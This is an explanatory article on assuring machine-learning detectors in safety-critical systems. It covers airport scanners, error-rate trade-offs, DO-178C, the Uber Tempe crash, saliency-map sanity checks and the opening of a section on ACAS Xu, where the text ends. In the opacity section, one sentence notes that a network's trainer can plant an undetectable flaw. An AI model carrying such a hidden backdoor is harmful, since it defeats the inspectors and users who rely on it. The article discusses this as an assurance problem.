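# Assurance of machine-learning components in safety-critical threat-detection systems

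## What threat-detection systems do and what it takes to certify one

A threat-detection system consists of the sensors, software and people that decide whether a dangerous object or situation is present and trigger a response. Airport baggage scanners are a familiar example. Armed forces use target recognisers to pick out vehicles in infrared or radar images, and cars and aircraft carry sensors that find pedestrians, obstacles and other traffic. "Threat" therefore covers accidental hazards as well as hostile objects. Engineers used to write the recognition step as explicit rules, but they increasingly use a machine-learning (ML) component, whose behaviour they fit to example data. Before anyone relies on the system, it needs assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The established assurance methods were developed for software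 that people wrote line by line.

### From sensor to response

At an airport checkpoint, a cabin bag passes through a computed-tomography (CT) scanner similar to those used in hospitals. An X-ray source and detectors circle the bag, and a computer turns their readings into a three-dimensional image. To look for explosives, the software can only estimate the material properties of each item and compare the estimates with official criteria, according to the US National Research Council's *Engineering Aviation Security Environments* (2013).

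*Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (Martz and Crawford, 2009) describes how scanners for checked bags in the United States detected explosives. The software separated the image into objects, then measured each object's density, mass and, on some machines, atomic number. It raised an alarm if the values fell in the range of a known explosive and there was enough of the material. Knives and firearms come in many shapes and materials, and vendors sell "automated prohibited items detection systems" (APIDS) to detect them. *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (EU Global Threats programme, 2026) explains that these systems use ML to recognise objects by their edges, dimensions and response to X-rays.

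This kind of ML component takes an image and outputs a score, for example between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the image resembles the threats in its training examples. The score is not necessarily a probability. The system raises an alarm if the score is above a separately set threshold and lets the bag through if it is below.

The system also includes the steps that follow an alarm. For checked bags, Martz and Crawford describe a chain in which an officer first looks at the image and may clear the bag. Staff then open any bag that remains in doubt or swab it for traces of explosive, and a disposal team takes over whatever they cannot clear. For cabin checkpoints at Frankfurt Airport, Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* presents the software as an aid to the staff who evaluate the X-ray images. Other checkpoints can run "alarm-only" screening, in which operators see only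 the flagged bags, according to a vendor's representative in a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reports European approval of one APIDS for alarm-only screening. The difference matters a good deal for safety, because under alarm-only screening no operator examines the image of a bag that the software has missed.

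A correct alarm does not stop a threat if the bag is then routed wrongly. DW, citing the broadcaster WDR, reports that monitors at Cologne/Bonn airport clearly flagged suspicious items in a bag, but the conveyor returned the bag to its owner, who walked into the secure area.

A military target recogniser works the same way with different components. An infrared camera or a radar supplies an image, and the ML component scores each region for resemblance to a target such as a tank. If a score exceeds the threshold, the system marks the region on an operator's display or passes a track to a weapon system. On a car, cameras and other sensors feed a component that scores what lies ahead, and the car brakes in response. On an aircraft, "detect-and-avoid" equipment looks for other traffic and prompts a change of course. The time available for a response ranges from minutes for a suitcase to perhaps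 a second or two for a pedestrian. The harm done by each kind of error also varies greatly between systems.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

There are two ways to be wrong. The miss rate is the share of real threats that raise no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one. Akcay and Breckon (2020), in *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*, a survey of ML for X-ray security, give the standard formulas in terms of four counts: true positives (TP, threats that raised an alarm), false negatives (FN, threats that did not), false positives (FP, harmless cases that raised an alarm) and true negatives (TN, harmless cases that did not). In those terms:

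- detection probability = TP / (TP + FN)
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), which is one minus the detection probability
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The National Academies committee found people in the field using "false alarm rate" and "probability of false alarm" interchangeably, and wanted to reserve "false alarm rate" for false alarms as a share of all bags scanned. The false alarm count also includes bags on which the machine could reach no decision, such as those with objects too dense for the X-rays. These bags go straight to manual inspection however good the recognition software is.

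Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is a poor substitute for either rate. If one bag in a million holds a threat, a device that never raises an alarm is 99.9999% accurate.

Lowering the threshold catches more threats and more harmless items together, and raising it does the reverse. The National Research Council's committee worked an example that shows the exchange in numbers. Suppose that one scan detects a threat with probability 0.9 and gives a false alarm on a harmless bag with probability 0.2. Scan each bag five times and count the alarms. The count serves as a score from 0 to 5, and the number of alarms needed to send the bag for inspection serves as the threshold. If the scans are independent, the binomial distribution gives the two error rates:

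| Alarms needed out of five scans | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 0.03% |

No row has both the highest detection rate and the lowest false-alarm rate. Better equipment can improve the whole table (requiring three alarms out of five scans beats a single scan on both rates), but once the equipment is fixed, somebody has to choose a row. The figures are also too favorable because they assume that the passes are independent. The committee argued that bumps on the conveyor would shift the bag between passes, which is reasonable, but a harmless item whose density matches that of an explosive will probably raise an alarm on every pass.

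### Why nearly every alarm is false

Both rates leave out how common threats are. Take a detector that catches 99% of threats and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless bags, and suppose that one bag in a million contains a threat. These are round numbers for illustration, since real detection figures are secret. Among a million bags there is one threat, and the detector flags it with probability 0.99. There are 999,999 harmless bags, and the detector flags about 50,000 of them. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

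0.99 / (0.99 + 49,999.95) ≈ 0.00002,

or about one in 50,000. The general formula, a case of Bayes' theorem, is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of bags with a threat, d the detection probability and f the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, the term (1 − p)f swamps everything else.

At 450 bags an hour, the minimum that Martz and Crawford give for checked baggage, a scanner running non-stop would take about 93 days to screen a million bags, and its staff would deal with a false alarm every two or three minutes. Martz and Crawford mention that people in the trade often call the probability of an alarm the probability of a false alarm. Stricter rules help only to a limited extent. Under the rule in the last row of the table, the scanner misses two threats in five, and still only about one alarm in 540 is real.

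The detector is still useful, because it cuts the search from a million bags to 50,000 and keeps the threat among them 99 times out of 100. But choosing the threshold means weighing missed threats against unnecessary inspections. Going from "three alarms out of five" to "four out of five" would avoid about 51,000 false alarms per million bags and raise the chance of missing the one threat by about 7 percentage points. The three-alarm rule is therefore worth keeping only if a missed threat is worse than roughly 700,000 unnecessary inspections. Most people would say a bomb on an aircraft is. The National Academies committee notes that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US screening agency, gave priority to detection and accepted many false alarms, at a cost of millions of dollars a year for each percentage point.

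The trade-off between misses and false alarms is different in other systems. A false alarm from a target recogniser can send a weapon towards a bus. A car that brakes hard for a shadow may cause the collision that the system is meant to prevent. Because both false alarms and misses can kill in these settings, lowering the detection threshold is not enough to make a system safe.

### How engineers train a neural network

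Most current ML detectors are neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. The first layer receives the pixels of the image and the last one outputs the score. Before training, the weights are more or less arbitrary, so the score is meaningless.

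Training needs a large set of examples labeled with the right answer, such as whether a bag holds a knife. For each example, the training program computes the score, measures how wrong it is with a formula called the loss, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A common loss for a bag that does hold a threat is −ln(s), where s is the score. A score of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and an adjustment that raises the score to 0.3 reduces the loss to 1.20. The program repeats this over all the examples many times. No one writes down what a knife looks like. Goodloe writes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA paper, that "the data is the algorithm".

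A detector that had memorised its examples would score perfectly on them and fail on new bags, so developers divide their data into separate parts. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe three. Developers use the training set to fit the network's weights. They use the validation set to compare versions and to pick the settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers, and they can also use it to choose the alarm threshold. The test set, which Durand and colleagues call the certification set, is for the final measurement. They want a separate quality team to hold it so that the developers never see it. A good result then suggests that the network will cope with new cases from the same conditions. All three sets have to represent the operational design domain, which is the stated conditions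 under which the system is meant to work.

Suitable data is scarce. The EU Global Threats programme calls weapon detectors "data constrained", because firearm parts rarely turn up in baggage and good images of them are slow and expensive to make. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Automated Threat Recognition For Aviation Security Applications* describes two trained recognisers for explosives, one based on statistical descriptions of the target materials and the other on a neural network. The neural network is more powerful but slower to adapt to a new threat, because it needs a lot of data.

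Researchers therefore create artificial examples. One cargo-scanning data set in Akcay and Breckon's survey has 110,000 harmless images for training. Its test set has 5,000 harmless images and 5,000 with threats, which its makers produced by projecting threat objects into harmless scans. Researchers can use it to measure the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on images of that kind. But because half of the test images contain threats, the share of alarms that are real in the test does not indicate the share at a port.

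### The vocabulary of assurance

A system is safety-critical, in Goodloe's definition, if its failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. Two checks on such a system have names that are easy to confuse. Verification asks whether the product meets its written requirements. Validation asks whether those requirements are right for the job. A scanner that meets a requirement to find metal knives passes verification, and if passengers can carry ceramic ones, validation should have caught the gap. (The validation set in machine learning is an unrelated use of the word.)

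Certification is an authority's formal decision that a particular product, used in a particular setting, meets the required standard. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) publishes a list of the automated detectors for cabin baggage that have met its Standard 1. In July 2026 the list had entries for two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, and each entry specified the scanner model, the algorithm version, the operating concept and the tray part numbers.

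For checked-bag scanners in the US, certification has meant passing a performance test. Martz and Crawford describe two preserved collections of bags, one with a threat in every bag and one with none. A scanner had to exceed a minimum detection probability for each category of explosive, exceed a higher minimum on average, and keep false alarms below a set limit. The test did not cover the human screeners. Its bags held nothing fragile, perishable or valuable, so they were unlike most people's luggage, and the National Academies committee reports that the TSA knew false-alarm rates at airports could be substantially higher than in the test. Martz and Crawford add that a review committee heard no evidence that detection in the field matched the certified figure. Such a test is therefore much better for comparing machines than for predicting how they will perform at an airport.

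*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quotes a common definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The original definition also requires the argument to be compelling and valid. Holloway and Graydon sensibly drop those adjectives, since a safety case can be a bad one. A safety case contains claims ("the scanner detects the listed explosives often enough"), evidence such as test results and hazard logs, and reasoning that connects the two. It should also state its context and its assumptions, for instance that the developers have identified all credible hazards, so that a reviewer can challenge each part separately.

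### The conventional route: DO-178C

Discussions of ML assurance often start from civil aviation because it has the most fully developed method of assuring software and an exemplary safety record. The central document is DO-178C. The standards body RTCA published the first version in 1982, and a joint committee with its European counterpart EUROCAE finished the current one in 2011. According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), it is the primary document by which the FAA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Transport Canada approve commercial airborne software. It is the obvious first standard to consider for an ML component that watches for hazards from an aircraft, but it does not govern baggage scanners or weapons.

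Certification begins with a hazard analysis of the whole aircraft. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out how each could fail, and grade the consequences from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". Durand and colleagues give an illustrative table for an aircraft that lands with the help of a camera. An erroneous pitch angle is rated catastrophic, and its probability must stay below one in a billion per approach. Failure to detect the runway is rated major, with a limit of one in 10,000, because the detector does not operate the controls directly and other parts of the aircraft monitor it.

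The grade sets the assurance level, from A for catastrophic failures down to E, for which DO-178C has no objectives. Higher levels require more checks, and someone other than the developer must do more of them.

The next step is to write the requirements. High-level requirements state what the software must do as seen from outside. Developers refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough for programmers to write code directly from them, as an engineer explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. For an invented system that warns pilots who are about to land with the wheels up, the high-level requirement might read: "Sound the warning within one second if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down." A low-level requirement would say which sensor to read, how often, and what to compare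 with what. The code could then be a single "if" statement with two conditions.

Under DO-178C, "one must trace every line of code to a requirement and vice-versa" (*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, 2023). Tracing requirements to code shows that the programmers implemented every requirement, and tracing code to requirements shows that they added nothing without a reason. Test cases trace to requirements in the same way, so the tester knows the expected result of each test beforehand.

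The last step asks whether the tests have exercised the code thoroughly enough, and here the levels part company. Three tests of the wheels-up warning show how:

1. At 400 feet with the gear unlocked, the warning must sound.
2. At 600 feet with the gear unlocked, it must stay silent.
3. At 400 feet with the gear locked, it must stay silent.

Level C requires statement coverage, meaning that the tests run every line, and the test at 400 feet with the gear unlocked is enough for this. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires the "if" to come out both true and false, so the test at 600 feet is also needed. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and this takes all three tests. Only the third test would detect a fault that left the gear reading stuck at "unlocked".

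DO-178C has limits even for conventional software. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed its implicit argument and found that the argument depends heavily on a separate safety assessment. Software can satisfy its high-level requirements and still fail at its intended function if those requirements poorly describe what the aircraft needs. Holloway and Graydon also found that the guidance seldom explains why meeting a given set of objectives should be enough. Much of the trust in the method therefore comes from its record with conventional software.

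The first steps of the route also work for an ML component. Durand and colleagues keep the hazard analysis and the assurance level unchanged, and their table gives runway detection an assurance level, Level C, as it would any other function. Problems begin when the requirements have to be refined into something a programmer could implement. There are also problems with the two-way trace, because nobody can match a trained weight to a requirement, and with the expected result for each test and the coverage measures. Configuration management, which records the exact version of everything that went into the product, must cover the training data as well as the code. Regulators and standards bodies have started to draft separate ML guidance for these steps.

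## Why a learned detector has no full specification to check against

A programmer can turn the requirement "Sound the warning if the landing gear is not locked down" into code, because the aircraft has a sensor that reports whether the gear is locked. No sensor reports whether a gun or a pedestrian is present. To code "detect a gun" or "detect a pedestrian", somebody would have to specify which X-ray readings amount to a gun or which pixel values amount to a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to do that completely, so developers use example data instead. This leaves conventional assurance methods without the detailed requirements they check software against.

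### From rules to examples

Suppose someone tries to write rules for recognizing a handgun in an X-ray image. A first rule might describe a handgun as a dense tube joined at an angle to a grip. This rule would flag some power drills. It would also miss a pistol whose barrel points straight at the X-ray source, because the image then shows no tube, and a pistol that has been taken apart and packed in two places. The writer can add a rule for each of these cases but can't tell when the list is complete. Even "a dense tube" needs its own rules to define it in terms of pixels.

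Aviation engineers have the same problem with runway detection. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, argues that no text or model can define every way a runway may look in different weather and light and through different sensors. Developers therefore use millions of images, "betting that the data experience will complete the requirement capture". *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA memorandum, treats data as "instances of the requirements". In DO-178C terms, the high-level requirement is still a sentence, but labelled images replace the low-level requirements.

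A labelled image is a much weaker specification than a written requirement. The requirement "below 500 feet" covers every height in that range, including those nobody tested, while a labelled image strictly covers only itself. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most are meaningless noise, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to collect. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a specification made of data will always be incomplete. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Some ML algorithms have inherent difficulty with this.

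Whoever labels the images also makes decisions that nobody may notice, such as whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. A reviewer can object to a doubtful sentence in a requirements document, but has little chance of noticing that a kind of image is missing from a set of a million.

### What happens to tracing and code coverage

The two-way trace between code and requirements loses its value with a neural network. The code is a general routine for multiplying and adding, and the same routine can recognise guns or runways depending on its weights. Every line therefore traces to "run the network", which is accurate but doesn't help a reviewer. Vidot and colleagues conclude that tracing can no longer show that the implementation is complete. It also cannot rule out unintended behaviour, because training may introduce some without adding any code.

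Code coverage is an even weaker check. A simple detector program has loops that work through the layers, a fixed function that replaces any negative sum with zero, and a final comparison between the score and the threshold. A single image passes through every layer and produces thousands of sums, some negative and some positive, so it exercises both outcomes of the test "is this sum negative?" Two images, one that raises an alarm and one that does not, exercise both outcomes of the final comparison. Each decision in this program has only one condition, so these two images satisfy even modified condition/decision coverage, the Level A measure.

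Full coverage from two images is almost no evidence that the detector recognises threats. A fault in the wheels-up warning would lie in the structure of the code, and tests that exercise the structure can find it, but a network's behaviour depends on its weights. If a bad detector's weights replace a good one's, the same lines run, and coverage is still 100% as long as the bad detector scores one image above the threshold and one below. Coverage remains useful for the conventional software around the network, such as the routine that resizes each image.

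### The operational design domain as a partial substitute

An operational design domain specifies where and when a detector has to find a pedestrian, even if developers cannot specify what a pedestrian looks like. A hypothetical domain for a detector of obstacles on runways might list paved runways, daylight, visibility above five kilometres and no snow. Unlike a collection of images, the domain is a document that a reviewer can read and dispute. Developers can also use it to decide what data to collect. Agogino and colleagues suggest checking that every requirement on the component refers to at least one condition in the domain and that every condition appears in at least one requirement. They also want data from the extremes of the conditions and from valid combinations of those extremes.

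Ten conditions with five possible values each give about 9.8 million combinations, some of which are impractical to photograph. Even a data set that covered them all would be complete only for the conditions on the list. Agogino and colleagues point out that this notion of completeness assumes the developers have identified all the relevant characteristics. If nobody thought of standing water, the data could cover every listed combination and still contain no images of a runway reflecting the sky. Adding standing water to the list would fix that omission but not the others that nobody has thought of.

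The National Academies describe many of these applications as "open worlds", in which new kinds of object appear even when every listed condition holds. A system should stop or hand over control when it leaves its domain, but it may need an ML component to recognise conditions such as fog, and that component will also make mistakes. Developers have to assume that their data vary in all the ways that matter, and the National Academies found that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

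### From a safety target to a detector requirement

Engineers can still say how often a detector may fail. Suppose that an aircraft meets an obstacle on the runway once in 10,000 landings, and that the authority tolerates one collision in 10 million landings. If every missed obstacle leads to a collision, the permitted miss rate is

(1 / 10,000,000) ÷ (1 / 10,000) = 1 / 1,000.

The detector can be allowed to miss at most one obstacle in 1,000. This limit depends on the operating conditions as well as on the safety target. At an airport where obstacles are ten times as common, the limit for the same safety target is one in 10,000.

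Suppose the camera takes ten frames of the runway during the approach, and the system raises an alarm if the detector finds the obstacle in any of them. Even a detector that misses the obstacle in 50% of frames would just meet the requirement if its errors in different frames were independent, because the chance of missing the obstacle in all ten would be 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024.

Successive frames show the same obstacle in the same light, so the detector's errors on them are unlikely to be independent. In the worst case, the detector always detects half of all obstacles and never detects the other half. Its miss rate per frame is still 50%, but the system misses half of all obstacles, 500 times the permitted rate. A much weaker dependence also breaks the requirement. If 1% of obstacles, perhaps grey ones on wet asphalt, are invisible to the detector in every frame, errors on the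 rest are independent, and the average miss rate per frame stays at 50%, the system misses about 1.1% of obstacles, 11 times the permitted rate.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a per-image requirement in this way for a component that warns taxiing pilots of "No Entry" signs. The safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, a counting rule like the one for repeated baggage scans. If errors are independent across images, the binomial distribution gives a maximum miss rate of about 12.4% per image, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%.

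Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but defends the assumption as a way of setting requirements and says that verification must not rely on it. That defence works only if the developers also test whole encounters. A network that misses one sign in ten throughout the encounter has a miss rate of 10% per image, which meets the requirement for single images, but it fails on 10% of signs, again 500 times the limit. Pai does keep a separate requirement for each taxi operation, which is the one that matters for safety. Determining how many encounters it takes to demonstrate such a rate is a separate statistical problem.

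The arithmetic also does not supply the missing specification. "One obstacle in 1,000" means one in 1,000 of the obstacles that aircraft will meet, and no one has a list of those. If the test set contains vehicles and animals but no lost wheels, the measured rate does not apply to wheels.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing away from any marked crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found from the system's recorded data that the radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph.

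| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
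| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. This recognition failure is the kind of error to expect from a learned component. The other failures came from rules that Uber's engineers had chosen, so they were faults in the specification and the conventional software.

Under the first of these rules, the software discarded an object's past positions whenever its classification changed, and treated the object as new. The pedestrian was walking steadily from left to right, but the software kept discarding the positions that showed this. The second fault was that the software had no likely goal to assign to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, as it did for other recognised objects, such as following their lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design lacked "a consideration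 for jaywalking pedestrians".

A third set of rules governed emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a build-up of braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. If the permitted braking could not prevent the crash after that second, the software did not apply it just to soften the impact, but sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. In Tempe the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended with 0.2 seconds left. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

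The one-second delay probably made less difference than the other faults. Only 1.2 seconds remained, and the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum at the permitted rate of build-up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 35 mph. The software had already lost far more time by predicting the wrong path for the previous 4.4 seconds.

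The faults in recognition and in the rules made each other worse. The software could use a pedestrian's movement to predict that she would cross, but only while it consistently classified her as a pedestrian, so a better recogniser might have hidden the gap in the rules. If the software had kept her past positions, it could have predicted her path without identifying what she was, and braking for something moving into the lane does not require a correct label.

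Uber later changed the software to keep past positions, removed the delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and allowed emergency braking to make a crash less severe. It then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version and reported that the system would have recognised the pedestrian and begun to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and because the new version also contained other changes, the result does not show how much each one contributed.

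The operational design domain gave no protection. Uber had limited tests in the area to mapped, non-highway roads, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow, but allowed them by day or night. The road in Tempe was dry, lit and mapped, and the car was within the speed limit. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company's operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included such encounters. Uber's engineers had still not provided for this hazard in the software.

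### Engineering with components that will make mistakes

The National Academies assume that perception components built with ML will never be perfect, and they propose changes to the engineering process around these components. Designers would divide the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk. For each scenario and ML component, they would specify how much training data to collect and in what respects the data must vary. They would then plot accuracy against the amount of data, set a target, and decide how far to reduce errors by collecting more data and how far to limit the consequences of the remaining errors elsewhere in the system.

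Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so it tends to sacrifice performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. This is often the wrong trade for a hazard detector. The National Academies propose giving more weight to errors in dangerous scenarios during training and measuring performance in each scenario separately. In Tempe, a test scenario with a person crossing away from a crosswalk would have had a good chance of exposing the missing provision, but somebody would have had to put that scenario in the catalogue first.

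One safeguard against omissions is to have several teams write the data requirements independently and compare the results. Differences would point to something that one team has overlooked. Agreement is weaker evidence that the requirements are complete than the National Academies suggest, since teams with the same background may well overlook the same things.

They also want each ML component to have a novelty detector that raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar for a reliable answer. Specifying one is close to paradoxical, because its developers need examples of novel objects, but once they have them, they will usually want to train the main component on them. And a network learns to represent only the features its training task requires, so a new object that differs in other ways may look familiar.

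The most practical proposal is for the component to report a calibrated confidence and for the rest of the system to act cautiously when that confidence is low. If the cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and gather more information. Uber's software, by contrast, treated an unknown object as stationary and ignored it unless it lay directly in the car's path. This approach can work without a complete specification of pedestrians, but only if the confidence figure is trustworthy.

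These are proposals for engineering and research, and the National Academies do not claim that the gap is closed. They find that current ML components "fall short of safety-critical standards" because the components discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. Others are working on the standards themselves. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews whether aerospace standards suit ML development, and AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out how to build a safety case for an ML component.

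### Do human operators have a specification?

One objection is that people have no full specification either. No one can write down how a baggage screener recognises a gun, and a driving examiner does not check a candidate against a complete definition of "pedestrian". People also make mistakes. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died in crashes on American roads in 2018, and that the large majority of these deaths were directly linked to human error. If society accepts drivers after a short test, it seems unfair to demand a complete specification for a machine.

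The reply is right that a complete specification should not be required, because that would rule out every learned detector, even one that was demonstrably safer than the people it replaced. But the death toll is only a total, so it does not show that any particular machine is safer. A fair comparison would need the rate of serious errors for people and machines in the same conditions.

An examiner learns more from a short test of a person than from a short test of a machine, because the examiner can assume the person knows what almost every adult knows. For example, a candidate does not have to show that they know people sometimes cross where they should not, or that an object still has a past after they change their mind about what it is. Nobody could assume this of Uber's software, which lacked both pieces of knowledge. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have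 had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The actual operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and for removing the second operator from each car. But distraction is a familiar weakness, and an employer can plan for it even without a specification of the human mind. The gap in the software was harder to foresee from outside, and it affected the whole of Uber's Volvo test fleet because every car was running the same system.

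## Opacity: why inspecting a trained network proves little

After the crash in Tempe, Uber could identify the rule that had discarded the pedestrian's past positions, because a programmer had written it. A trained network consists of weights rather than written rules. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but doing so reveals little about how the network will behave.

### Size, meaning and secrecy

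People call a neural network a "black box" when it is too large to read, when its weights don't correspond to any human concept, or when its owner keeps it secret.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list test networks with a few hundred to 138 million parameters (the weights and other trained constants). Reading the largest network's parameters at one per second would take more than four years without a break, while a network with 13,000 parameters would take less than four hours.

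Someone who read all 13,000 numbers in the network would still not know what it does. A weight of 0.37 sets how strongly one unit affects another. It does not stand for "barrel" or "wheel", and its effect on the score depends on thousands of other weights.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle to inspection, because manufacturers protect weights and training data as trade secrets and governments classify detection criteria and miss rates. Access removes this obstacle, but it doesn't reveal what the weights mean. It also allows a computer to examine a network too large for a person to read, but this helps only if somebody can specify what the computer should look for. An assessor should still ask for access, mainly to read documents such as the labelling instructions, the test records and the list of known failures.

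### What code review does for ordinary software

Suppose the programmer of the wheels-up warning had typed "or" instead of "and", so that the warning sounds if the aircraft is below 500 feet or the gear is not locked. A reviewer would see at once, without running the program, that the warning would sound whenever the aircraft cruises, because the gear is up then. This conclusion holds for every altitude above 500 feet, whereas a test covers one altitude at a time.

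Reading a network's weights does not show a reviewer whether they are correct. If somebody changed a weight from 0.41 to 0.14, a comparison with the approved file would reveal the change, but no requirement specifies which value is right, and the approved file may be the faulty one. Deliberate faults are even harder to find. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a network can plant a flaw that no efficient inspection will detect.

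### Heat maps and the sanity checks

Since the weights are unreadable, researchers have tried to explain individual outputs instead. For images, a common method is the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. If a detector computed its score as 3*a* − 2*b* from two pixels *a* and *b*, the map would show 3 for the first and −2 for the second. A neural network's gradient varies from image to image, so each image needs its own map. A map that highlights the gun is reassuring, while one that highlights the tray might show that the detector relies on a shortcut.

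A saliency map can look right without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels, though it could only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. If a method explains what a network has learned, its maps should change a great deal in both tests.

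The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed as the experimenters randomized the network's learned weights. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed.

Other methods gave mixed results. Some multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the object's outline appears in the map regardless of the gradient. In one example, a bird was still recognisable after the experimenters had randomised several blocks of layers, although the map's positive and negative values no longer correlated with those of the original map. A viewer could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

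Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, an untrained program that uses no information about the network. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. This is a danger for X-ray screening because an edge detector would highlight the sharp edges of a metal gun even if the network's score depended on something else in the bag.

Later work has qualified these findings without overturning them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the task and data. Guided Backpropagation, for example, passed on specially built images with several objects. The same paper accepts that a map independent of the network is useless for debugging it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) still cites the original results as showing that only two methods fully passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods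 Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests from networks that label a whole image to networks that also locate objects in it, which is closer to what a scanner or a car needs.

A method can pass these tests without helping anyone find a fault, because the tests show only that its maps depend on the network and its training. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* points out that the correct map is generally unknown. A more useful experiment for assurance would give inspectors a mixture of sound detectors and detectors with known faults, and compare how many faults they found with and without the maps.

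Specialists disagree about how much explanations can contribute. Vidot and colleagues see them as a possible replacement for the lost trace between code and requirements, and say that the designer, the certifying authority, the pilot and the accident investigator might each need one. Goodloe is more sceptical. A recording of the network's internal state would help accident investigators, and technical displays help developers debug, but he doubts that either does much for assurance. Explanations for users may increase trust in a system that does not deserve it. Goodloe has the better case for certification, because a heat map explains the network's output for only one image, while a certifier must consider all the images that nobody has examined.

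### The ACAS Xu networks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has looked at. The standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

An early version of ACAS Xu used a table to look up the right advice for each situation. The table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe the result. The system works from seven quantities:

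- the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder")
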